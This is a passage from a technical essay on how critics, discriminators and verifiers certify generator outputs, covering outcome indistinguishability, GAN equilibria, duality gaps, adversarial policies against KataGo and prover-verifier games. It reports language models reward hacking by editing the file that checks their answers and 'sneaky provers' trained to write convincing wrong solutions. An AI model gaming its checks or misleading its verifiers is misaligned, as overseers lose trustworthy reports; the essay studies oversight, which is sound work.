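*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. A test receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or drawn at random using the predicted probability. The predictor succeeds if, for every test in the class, the probabilities of accepting the two kinds of outcome differ by at most ε.

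Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups. A predictor that gives every patient a one-half chance of survival then passes every efficient test. As with the ideal GAN critic, a constant output is the best available, though here the patients' true chances differ. Dwork and colleagues note that observation can't refute this predictor, which is a demanding standard for a model of the world, but that it can still be wrong about every patient.

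The errors an auditor can detect depend on the auditor's level of access. Dwork and colleagues define four levels: outcomes alone, outcomes with the predictions, the ability to query the predictor about any patient, and the predictor's code. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the predictor gives half of them 90% and the other half 10%, by a rule too complex for the auditor to work out. An auditor who sees only patient files and outcomes finds nothing wrong, because real and simulated survival are both 50% in every group the auditor can identify. An auditor who also sees the predictions can find the error by checking the patients given 90%, since only about half of them survived.

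When auditors see only outcomes, the standard is essentially multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average within each of a chosen set of groups. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) equates multiaccuracy with Trevisan and colleagues' notion. Whether auditors see outcomes alone or predictions as well, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² can satisfy every test of size s. When auditors can also query the predictor, Dwork and colleagues' construction grows much faster, and they gave evidence that for some real-world patterns no small predictor can pass. They conclude that auditors of risk predictions, for example in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm.

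### The limit set by the reference

The formula for d_F contains two distributions and a class of critics, but no term for truth, quality or safety, so a win can certify these only to the extent that the reference has them. A generator that matched the photograph collection would also copy its share of badly blurred pictures, and one that matches a collection of programs will copy its share of security holes. A stronger critic makes the generator match the reference more closely, including its flaws.

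The same pressure keeps the generator from improving on the reference. Suppose 30% of the reference answers are wrong, and the critic class includes a program that checks answers perfectly. A generator that was always right would differ from the reference by 0.3 on that critic, so it couldn't win at any smaller margin. To match the reference, it would have to make mistakes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains a small language model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, and at a perfect equilibrium that model would make GPT-5-Chat's errors as often as GPT-5-Chat does.

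Arora and colleagues suggest that if the human visual system resembles a neural network of moderate size, a generator that fools such networks will also make pictures that look real to people, even if it hasn't learned the distribution. That may be enough for pictures. But if the same were true of a medical answer or a program, the output would look right to both the critic and a human overseer, so the overseer's own impression would add little to the critic's.

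Outcome indistinguishability has an advantage here because it compares predictions with what happened rather than with what someone wrote. But it can test them only against the outcomes that were recorded. If a hospital records only the patients who return for follow-up, a predictor can match the records perfectly and still be wrong about the rest.

An overseer can improve the certificate by improving the reference. If experts remove every flawed example, r_ref is zero and the limit on the flaw becomes ε/(w − f). The guarantee then depends on whether the experts found the flaws, whether some critic in the class can detect them, and whether the margin is small enough for the harm at stake.

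| Claim about the generator's outputs | Does a win with margin ε certify it? |
|---|---|
| Every average that a critic in the class can compute is within ε of the reference's | Yes |
| A larger critic, or one that reads whole batches, would also fail to separate them | No |
| They are as varied as the reference | Only if the critic class is strong enough for that kind of generator |
| A given flaw is about as rare as in the reference | Only to within ε/(w − f), and only if a critic in the class can detect it |
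| They are true, good or safe | Only as far as the reference is, and within the same limits |

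## What trained critics know in practice, and how to test for equilibrium

A critic's outputs settle near one half when the generator matches its reference, but an overseer can't infer a match from such outputs alone. An untrained critic, a critic too weak to detect the remaining differences, and a critic that has forgotten earlier fakes can all hover around one half. Many trained critics also never become flat, and an average near one half can hide confident outputs on a few cases.

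### A flaw in one output in 1,000

Suppose a generator matches a collection of portraits perfectly, except that one in 1,000 of its pictures shows a three-eyed face, which no real portrait does. The ideal discriminator outputs 0 for each three-eyed face, because it can only be fake. For every other picture it outputs 1/(1 + 0.999), or about 0.50025, because the generator produces ordinary faces 0.999 times as often as they occur in the collection.

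On an even mix of real and generated pictures, this discriminator is right 50.05% of the time. It labels every ordinary face real, so it classifies all the real pictures correctly but only one fake in 1,000. Its AUC is 0.5005, where 0.5 is chance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.00035 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693. All three figures are close to their equilibrium values, even though the discriminator correctly identifies each flawed picture as fake with certainty.

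Counting correct verdicts is an impractical way to find this flaw, because an overseer would need about 4 million test pictures before an excess of 0.05 percentage points was twice its standard error. Looking at the lowest scores takes far fewer pictures. A batch of 3,000 generated pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one three-eyed face, and the ideal discriminator would give it the lowest score.

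A trained discriminator might not reject a three-eyed face. With 64 generated pictures in each training batch, such a face would appear about once in 16 batches. Learning to reject these faces would raise the discriminator's average payoff by only 0.0007, so training would push it only weakly to do so.

### Discriminators that memorised their training data

Other discriminators are far from flat for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the pictures. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained a family of GANs called BigGAN on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested the discriminators on real photographs from the training set and from a validation set not used in training. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of the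 validation photographs, whichever method the researchers used to regularise them.

Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminators had memorised the training set. They didn't consider this a failure, because a discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful signal during training, which it can do without generalising.

They also described 50–55% as no better than random guessing, but the validation set contained only real photographs, so a discriminator that accepted its training photographs and rejected everything else would score close to 0% on it. A contributor to *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, an online discussion of the result, made this point and suggested that the network behaves erratically on pictures unlike any it has trained on.

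The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, so it must have been rejecting nearly all of the generated pictures, which are new in every batch. If it rejected nearly all fakes and accepted half of the unseen photographs, it would be right about 75% of the time on an even mix. It may therefore have learned more about the generator's pictures than you would conclude from its validation accuracy. But whether it accepted a photograph depended heavily on whether that photograph was in the training set, and that doesn't help an overseer judge a new picture.

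### A critic that seemed to reach equilibrium

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, the generator simulates a stock market by continuing a stream of messages that place, cancel or fill orders for Google's shares. The critic scores continuations of 500 messages. Before the generator began to exploit it, the critic had an AUC of 0.51 on held-out data, which is close to chance.

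Anyone watching only the AUC would have concluded at the low point that the simulated market was almost indistinguishable from the real one. But the critic's outputs weren't flat. The cross-entropy, which is the average penalty for inaccurate probability estimates, peaked near 0.80 nats, while a critic that always output one half would have scored 0.693. The scores still varied between message streams, but the variation had almost nothing to do with which streams were real. (This was a Wasserstein critic, whose raw scores aren't probabilities, so the figure also depends on how the researchers converted them.)

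The market wasn't a close match either. The researchers measured its realism with 21 statistics that the critic didn't supply, including trading volumes and the time between messages. In versions saved shortly before the low point, the average error across ten runs was only 17.6% lower than before adversarial training. The error in the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, grew by 34%. The critic saw the stream of messages but not the list of standing orders, which determines the spread.

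The researchers used only the outside statistics to decide which version to keep, so that a generator couldn't be selected for fooling its critic. This was sensible because, in another experiment where the critic read the generator's internal representation of the market instead of the messages, its rewards rose as realism fell. The correlation between reward and measured error was between 0.5 and 0.8.

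### Forgetting, replay and warm-up

Ma and colleagues kept old comparisons in the training data so their discriminator wouldn't forget failures missing from the latest batch. Damani and colleagues used a related method in their work on language models.

In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, an arithmetic puzzle, the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. Models trained on the flawed check alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. When a discriminator was added to the training, cheating increased around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that a model had written the answer.

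Once cheating disappears, however, the latest outputs contain almost no examples of it. The researchers therefore draw half of the discriminator's examples of model output from a store of recent outputs that passed the check, and half from a random sample of all such outputs since training began. Suppose cheating made up 20% of the passing outputs for 10 steps out of 200. It would then make up about 1% of the random sample, so the discriminator would still receive a few examples.

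The method also includes a warm-up of 20 steps in which only the discriminator trains, because an untrained discriminator's scores would push the generator in arbitrary directions. After that, the discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the newest batch falls below 80%. This rule keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator, but it also makes the discriminator's accuracy a poor indicator of equilibrium. Accuracy tends to stay near 80% because the discriminator stops training above that threshold and starts again when the generator catches up.

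When the discriminator in the same project read complete short stories, it relied heavily on a trivial feature, their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable when Damani and colleagues instead gave the discriminator a summary of each story's plot, style and tone.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train a model that plays chords along with a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone had led the model to repeat a few safe chords. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updated once for every five updates of the model. After that, it updated only when the reward it gave the model, −log(1 − D), had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates.

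A reward of 1.0 corresponds to an output of about 0.63, so the discriminator is not trained until it rates the model's chords as more likely real than not. A discriminator that output one half for everything would give a reward of only 0.69 and stay frozen under this rule, even if a little more training would have let it distinguish the model's chords from human ones. An overseer who saw a flat output from such a system would first need to check whether the discriminator was still learning.

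### Using what remains in a discriminator

Developers usually discard the discriminator after training. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) asked whether it could be used to improve the finished generator's output. At equilibrium it couldn't, because it would give every sample the same score, so any improvement is evidence that training did not end at equilibrium.

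Their method uses the fact that an ideal discriminator reveals the ratio r = p_data/p_g, which equals D/(1 − D). The program generates a sample and keeps it with probability r/M, where M is the largest ratio that any sample has. For the generator that made too many sharp photographs, the calculation is:

| | Sharp | Slightly blurred | Badly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's share | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
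| Ratio r | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Probability of keeping the photograph | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share among the photographs kept | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The program discards half of the photographs, and the rest have exactly the proportions of the real collection. If the generator already matched the collection, r and M would both be 1 and the program would keep every photograph.

Real discriminators were very far from that. When Azadi and colleagues applied the formula to 20,000 generated ImageNet pictures, 98.9% had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept. They had to shift the scores to make the method usable, and so lost the guarantee of matching the real proportions. Even so, the Inception score of their best generator rose from 62.36 to 76.08.

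This gain alone doesn't prove a mismatch. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, so discarding ambiguous pictures could raise it even if the generator matched the real collection. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better evidence because it compares generated pictures with real ones, using the internal features of a recognition network. The FID fell from 14.79 to 13.57 (lower is better), a much smaller improvement of about 8%.

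The researchers also trained a new output layer for the discriminator on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, because the original layer didn't produce probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the discriminator's internal features contained useful information, but its original scores might have been less useful.

Azadi and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the generator hadn't already learned what the discriminator had: training may have stopped too early, both networks have limited capacity, and detecting an error in a distribution may be easier than producing the distribution correctly.

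Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018) avoided the need to know M in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their program holds one sample at a time and repeatedly generates a possible replacement. It always accepts a replacement with a higher ratio r, and accepts one with a lower ratio with probability r(new)/r(current). After up to 640 proposals, it outputs the sample it holds.

The method needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Turner and colleagues found that the discriminators' probabilities were unreliable and used held-out data to correct them. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score of a simple GAN rose from 2.88 to 3.11 with the raw probabilities and to 3.38 with the corrected ones, so more than half of the gain depended on the correction. An overseer could be badly mistaken in reading a raw output of 0.5 as an even chance that a picture was real.

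Their acceptance rates also indicate how far these GANs were from equilibrium. The program accepted more than 20% of replacements when the discriminator's AUC was below 0.90, and about 10% when it was 0.95. At equilibrium the AUC would be 0.5 and the program would accept every replacement.

In *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched for better random inputs to the generator instead of rejecting finished pictures. Their program repeatedly makes small random changes to the input, favouring inputs that are likely under the original input distribution and lead to high discriminator scores. If the discriminator is ideal and the generator can produce everything in the data, the resulting pictures follow the real distribution exactly. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the Inception score of an existing GAN from 8.22 to 9.09 without further training.

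*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several later methods that build on discriminator rejection sampling, but notes that they require a lot of computation. These methods can all change how often the generator's existing outputs appear, but none can add a kind of output that the generator never makes. If such a method produces no gain, the generator may have reached equilibrium, the discriminator may be poor, or the generator's only error may be that it leaves out some kinds of output.

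### Information below the output

A discriminator can have informative internal features even when its output is flat. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) divides the network into a part that computes a list of features f(x), a weighted sum A f(x), and a final function that turns the sum into a probability. If the output is the same for every real picture, the weighted sum must be too. But with 1,000 features, that fixes only one direction, and the features can vary freely in the other 999. For example, one feature could measure blur precisely but have a weight of zero.

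The argument shows only that such features are possible. The discriminator's task doesn't require it to keep them, and Mao and colleagues conclude that a network trained to classify objects will often supply better features for a similar classification task. They do cite an early success, DCGAN, whose developers used a discriminator's features to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. To use such features, an overseer needs labelled examples of whatever they want to detect, since the discriminator's output no longer indicates which features matter.

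*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) changed the discriminator's task instead. The aim was to detect unusual events in video using a network trained only on normal scenes. The generator reconstructs each frame, and it should do worse on frames unlike those in its training data. The ordinary discriminator was unreliable at assessing these reconstructions. Its performance fluctuated sharply even between consecutive passes through the data, and with too much training it could make errors on realistic fakes.

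They therefore froze the trained generator and kept an earlier copy, saved at the end of its first pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator for 75 more steps to separate good examples from bad ones. The good examples were real frames and the trained generator's reconstructions. The bad examples were the earlier copy's reconstructions and artificial anomalies, each made by averaging two of those reconstructions and passing the result through the trained generator.

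On a standard video collection, the AUC for detecting unusual frames rose by 5.2 percentage points to 98.1%. The discriminator could now assess quality because its new labels separated good reconstructions from bad ones, rather than real from generated. As with planted errors, the critic gained this ability from examples already known to be bad. The result is good evidence that a critic can recover from the flat point if its task changes, but it doesn't show that the original critic had kept this ability.

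### Training a fresh critic

Training a new critic is a more reliable way to check a generator than using the existing one, which may be weak or frozen, or may have lost what it learned earlier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) developed this idea in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The tester freezes the generator, collects equal numbers of real and generated samples, and splits them into a training set and a test set. A new classifier learns to tell real from generated samples on the training set, and the tester measures its accuracy on the test set.

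If the two distributions are identical, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n for n test samples. With 2,000 samples the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. Testing on samples held out from training keeps the classifier from scoring well just by memorising its training examples.

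Rarer differences take more test samples to detect. The best classifier for the generator with too many sharp photographs is right 60% of the time, and 100 test samples put that two standard errors above chance. Detecting the three-eyed faces this way would take 4 million, though checking the samples with the lowest scores could again find them sooner if the classifier saw enough examples to learn the flaw.

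A newly trained critic can miss common flaws too. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (2023) describes a discriminator trained to separate real pictures from those of a text-to-image model. In theory it could correct any difference between the two, but in practice it may not detect some errors, such as missing objects. Accuracy near 50% therefore applies only to the kind of classifier tested.

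High accuracy can also mislead, because the classifier may have found a difference that doesn't matter. The trading researchers therefore hid absolute prices, absolute times and order numbers from their critic. Those details would have made the fake streams easy to identify, whether or not the simulated trading was realistic.

### The duality gap

A fresh critic tests the generator alone, but equilibrium is a property of the pair. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed measuring both sides with the duality gap:

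DG(G, D) = max over D′ of V(D′, G) − min over G′ of V(D, G′)

The first term is the payoff of the best new discriminator against the frozen generator, and the second is the payoff of the frozen discriminator against the best new generator. The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by changing while the other stays fixed. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

In the photograph example, the ideal discriminator's payoff is −1.34. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator could reduce that payoff to −1.77 by making only badly blurred photographs, which have the highest score, so the gap is about 0.43. If the generator instead matched the collection while the discriminator kept its old scores, the first term would fall to −1.39. The gap would still be about 0.38 even though the generator was perfect, so a large gap may be due to the discriminator.

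The gap can also stay large because the game has no pure equilibrium. In the toy GAN whose two players choose between A and B, every pair of fixed choices has a gap of 1, while the mixed equilibrium has a gap of zero. To detect a mixed equilibrium, a tester has to treat each player as a mixture, for example by averaging payoffs over several saved versions of the networks.

Nobody can search every possible opponent. Grnarova and colleagues instead start from the current discriminator and train it further against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps, then do the same for the generator against the frozen discriminator. They use separate data to train the GAN, to find the new opponents and to calculate the final payoffs, because an opponent would look stronger than it is on the data used to find it.

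They tested this on artificial data with 8, 20 or 25 clusters of points. Stable training covered every cluster and ended with gaps of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.03. Unstable training covered at most three clusters and ended with gaps of 13, 1.22 and 12.09. A generator that came to produce only one kind of handwritten digit had a steady gap above zero, so a gap that has stopped changing doesn't establish equilibrium.

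They also compared four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10. Lower is better in every column, and a discriminator that gives every image a probability of 1/2 of being real has a payoff of −1.39.

| GAN | FID | New discriminator's payoff | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator rewarded with log D | 28.65 | −1.07 | 2.36 |
| The same, with limits on the discriminator's slope | 22.25 | −1.31 | 0.21 |
| The same, with slope limits and a slope penalty | 23.46 | −1.30 | 0.23 |
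| Wasserstein GAN with a slope penalty | 72.23 | −0.20 | 4.53 |

All three measures rank the GANs in the same order. While the first GAN was training, however, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the new discriminator's payoff. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while its discriminator got worse. An overseer who cares only about the generator would do better to use the new discriminator's payoff, which is also quicker to compute.

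Apart from sampling error, the estimated gap can be too small but not too large, because a limited search may miss the best opponent. For one failed GAN, the estimate rose from 10.84 after 500 search steps to 13.7 after 2,000. Comparisons between GANs can still be fair if each search has the same number of steps, but a small gap on its own may result from a poor search.

The measure is also insensitive to rare flaws. The gap for the generator of three-eyed faces and its ideal discriminator is about 0.0007. In one of the researchers' tests, the new discriminator's payoff varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between repeated runs, which would hide a difference that small.

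### A new opponent for a frozen player

Exploitability is one player's share of the duality gap, the amount that a newly trained best opponent could gain against that player alone. Go provides some of the clearest evidence that a very strong system can still be highly exploitable. A program that learns by playing copies of itself wins about half of its games however many weaknesses it has, because its opponents share them. That win rate, like a critic's output of one half, is therefore not enough to establish that training has reached equilibrium.

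Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo, a leading Go program trained mainly through self-play, and trained a new program only to beat it. The new program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. KataGo had not learned to avoid these blunders by playing ordinary opponents, including copies of itself.

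Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and changed the design of its network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

Strong play against the usual opponents, or even against past attackers, is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium. A successful attacker proves that a weakness exists, but not how often it would matter in ordinary use, and an unsuccessful one may only have needed more training. Failure is even less conclusive in tests that use less computation by choosing the strongest opponent from a set of saved versions. In Go, for example, self-play had not produced the winning strategy.

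For a critic, the equivalent test is to freeze it and train a new generator to score well against it. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments did this with GANs, and the scores rose while the images deteriorated. The test is especially relevant when a developer stops training a critic but continues to rely on it, because later generators can adapt to the critic while it stays fixed. The tester also needs an independent way to judge the outputs that score well, since the frozen critic's scores will be high whether the new generator has found a weakness or learned to produce good outputs.

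## How the order of moves decides what a verifier learns

Some training games include an independent way to judge outputs from the start. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for neural networks. The verifier acts as the critic and learns to predict whether the answer to a question is yes or no. The prover replaces the generator. It sends the verifier a message supporting "yes" and scores well when the verifier predicts "yes".

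The prover-verifier game breaks two premises of the GAN result. A generator can make real and generated samples indistinguishable by copying the data, but a prover can't make a wrong answer right, because the question determines the correct answer. The game also isn't zero-sum, since both players do best if the verifier accepts when the true answer is yes.

### Losses, completeness and soundness

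Let p be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes" after reading the question and the message. The verifier loses −log p if the true answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. The prover loses −log p either way. At p = 0.9, both players lose 0.11 if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the prover still loses 0.11, but the verifier loses 2.30.

The indifference condition still applies, but only among the prover's possible messages for a single question. If the answer is no and a good verifier rejects every message, the prover is indifferent among them. It would do better with a question whose answer is yes, but it can't choose its questions. The verifier can therefore output 1 on some questions and 0 on others without giving the prover any reason to change its messages.

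Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be complete and sound, two terms they take from complexity theory. A verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to accept when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can get it to accept when the answer is no. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is a product of smaller whole numbers, and the verifier can divide but can't search for factors. A prover can send 89, and the verifier can check that 89 × 97 is 8,633. If the number were prime, no message would pass the check. In the terms used for other critics, a sound verifier has perfect power against false claims, and a complete one raises no false alarms when the prover sends a good proof.

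### The eight orderings

In a zero-sum game with a value, it makes no difference which player commits first if both can randomise. The order can matter a great deal in a prover-verifier game, where committing means fixing the network's weights. If one player commits first and the other plays its best response, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues compared the possible orders, including when the players see the particular question and its label.

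| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, case, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, case | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, case | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, case, verifier | No | No | The verifier never has to check anything |
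| Case, prover, verifier | No | No | The same |
| Case, verifier, prover | No | No | The same |
| Case, both players at once | No | No | The same |

In the last four rows, the verifier chooses its weights after seeing the case. If the correct answer is "yes", weights that output "yes" to everything give it a loss of zero. It doesn't need the prover's message, and it learns nothing that would help with another question.

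If the prover commits first and the case comes last, the verifier can adapt to what the prover's messages reveal. Informative messages help the verifier accept true claims and reject false ones, and the prover loses more from the rejections than it gains from the acceptances. The prover therefore does best to reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. If the two answers are equally common, a verifier that can't solve the problem alone then outputs one half for every question, as the ideal discriminator does.

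When both players choose their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message. This second equilibrium holds because the prover can't gain by sending proofs that the verifier won't read, and reading messages that contain no proofs wouldn't help the verifier.

A verifier that commits to its checking rule first has an incentive to choose one that is sound and complete. If the rule has a hole, the prover will exploit it, and the verifier will lose more than it would have with a sound rule. If the rule is sound and complete, the prover's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, so the verifier's loss is zero. This result assumes that at least one such rule is available to the verifier.

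### The binary erasure channel

Anil and colleagues worked through the effect of order in a very small game. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prover wants the verifier to output 1 every time, and the verifier sees only the message. The prover can send "1" only if the input is 1, and "0" only if it is 0, so these two messages are proofs. It can also send a blank with either input. (The name comes from communications theory, where an erasure channel either delivers a bit intact or loses it.)

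Suppose the prover commits first. It never sends "0", which would only prove that the verifier should reject, but it sends "1" in a fraction a of the cases where it can. The verifier always accepts a "1". When the verifier receives a blank, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 − a)/(2 − a) that the input was 1.

| Share of true cases the prover proves (a) | Verifier's probability of "1" after a blank | Prover's average loss |
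|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Every proof the prover sends gives the verifier more reason to distrust its blank messages. When the input is 0, the prover can send nothing more convincing than a blank, so its best strategy is never to send a proof.

The result reverses if the prover treats the verifier as fixed. Suppose the prover proves half of the true cases, so the verifier gives a blank a probability of 0.33. Proving every true case would lower the prover's average loss from 0.82 to 0.55 if the verifier didn't change. The verifier responds by giving blanks a lower probability, which increases the advantage of providing a proof. Training ends with the prover proving every true case and the verifier accepting only proofs.

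Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent reaches this outcome, apart from a small error from softening the verifier's labels. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that the prover initially sends every permitted message some of the time. The second assumption rules out the useless equilibrium, because the verifier sees enough proofs to learn that they are reliable. They also proved that if the prover's gradient takes the verifier's reaction into account, training ends with only blank messages.

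### Two tests with a frozen verifier

A verifier's accuracy during training is a poor guide to whether it is sound. It might be relying on an accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with false claims, and a different prover could avoid that feature. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, then trained the prover further against it and, in a separate attack, used an optimiser to adjust each message directly to maximise the verifier's chance of accepting. These attacks also test whether the verifier has reached the solution of the verifier-first game, even though the two networks were trained in alternation.

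On the erasure channel with 16 possible messages, the verifier accepted every true case and no false ones under both attacks. For comparison, the researchers trained another verifier with a prover that always wanted it to be right. That verifier accepted every true case too, but it also accepted every false one. (Their tables give its precision as zero, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts true cases. The captions call the figure specificity, the share of false cases rejected, which fits.)

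The second task used 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch. The verifier judged the claim by looking there. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and scored 0.99 when the researchers optimised the messages directly.

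This shows that training can find a sound protocol, but not that it does so reliably. The second result comes from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier was most robust, and its performance fluctuated throughout.

### When no perfect rule exists

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that the case for letting the verifier commit first is weaker when the verifier can randomise and make some mistakes. They constructed a four-question example in which a valid protocol exists, but being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

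The verifier minimises its average loss, but soundness must hold on every question. Suppose one checking rule never fails on common questions but always fails on a rare type that makes up 3% of the total, and another fails 10% of the time on every type. A verifier that minimises its average error rate will choose the first rule and leave the rare type unprotected. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that scoring the players on their worst case restores the equivalence, at least approximately. But training on the worst case is much harder, because a finite sample may not contain it.

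The verifier can also ask questions. To check whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, for example, it can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The random choice is useful because the prover can't prepare for the question, whereas the coin toss in the toy GAN decided the verdict itself.

In a test with language models, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier. The researchers took working Python programs, added subtle bugs to some, and checked that each altered program failed at least one test. Every protocol they tried improved on a verifier trained alone, and the best two raised accuracy by around 11%.

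### Helpful and sneaky provers

In the best-known application to language models, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

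They then trained the model as a prover with two roles. The helpful prover got the highest reward for a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover got it for a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The main verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained a new verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, drawn from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. Then they froze the verifier and trained the prover against it. They ended the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and included those wrong solutions in the next verifier's training data.

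The sneaky prover generally needed more training steps to catch up in later rounds. The researchers also trained separate attackers against the frozen verifiers. After the first round, none of them beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps, but two of the three kinds of attack could still beat a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

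Another of their experiments separates a sample's origin from its quality. They trained a very small discriminator to tell which of the two provers had written a solution. Its AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed near 0.5 in the last round, as it would at a GAN's equilibrium. Yet the verifiers had become better at picking a correct solution from a batch in which half the solutions were correct, so their scores carried more information about correctness.

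The two changes may be connected. The helpful prover is usually right and the sneaky one usually wrong, so a verifier can score well by recognising each prover's style without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found that the two provers remained easy to tell apart under a different reward that put taking the assigned role ahead of being convincing. With that reward, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier no longer rose consistently.

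People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. These results come from the main study, in which 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements of solutions from the helpful prover and the comparison models. The analysis left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

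The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot study in which only ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. If the result holds, the method also produces a model that gets better at misleading people.

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). This "legibility tax" arises partly because one model has to both find the answer and explain it in a way that a weaker model can check.

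In February 2026, Kim and Lee proposed dividing the work between a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to get the right answer and then froze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must keep the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator, which also sees the true answer, writes a convincing case for a wrong one. Kim and Lee proved that in the verifier-first game, an equilibrium requires a translator that keeps the solver's answers and a verifier that is complete and sound.

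They used small, older models: Llama-2-7b-chat was the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B was the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. They acknowledge that this gap may be partly because the ordinary prover lacked space to reason before writing its proof.

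Preserving accuracy is a modest achievement for a translator that copies the solver's answer. An overseer would care more about whether the verifier can reject the 43% of answers that are wrong. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier improved somewhat, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

One of their examples also raises doubts about whether the translations became easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates today's figure as 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but answers 126. The faithful solution is shorter than before, but it leaves out the step where the two solutions differ.

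### Producing errors on purpose

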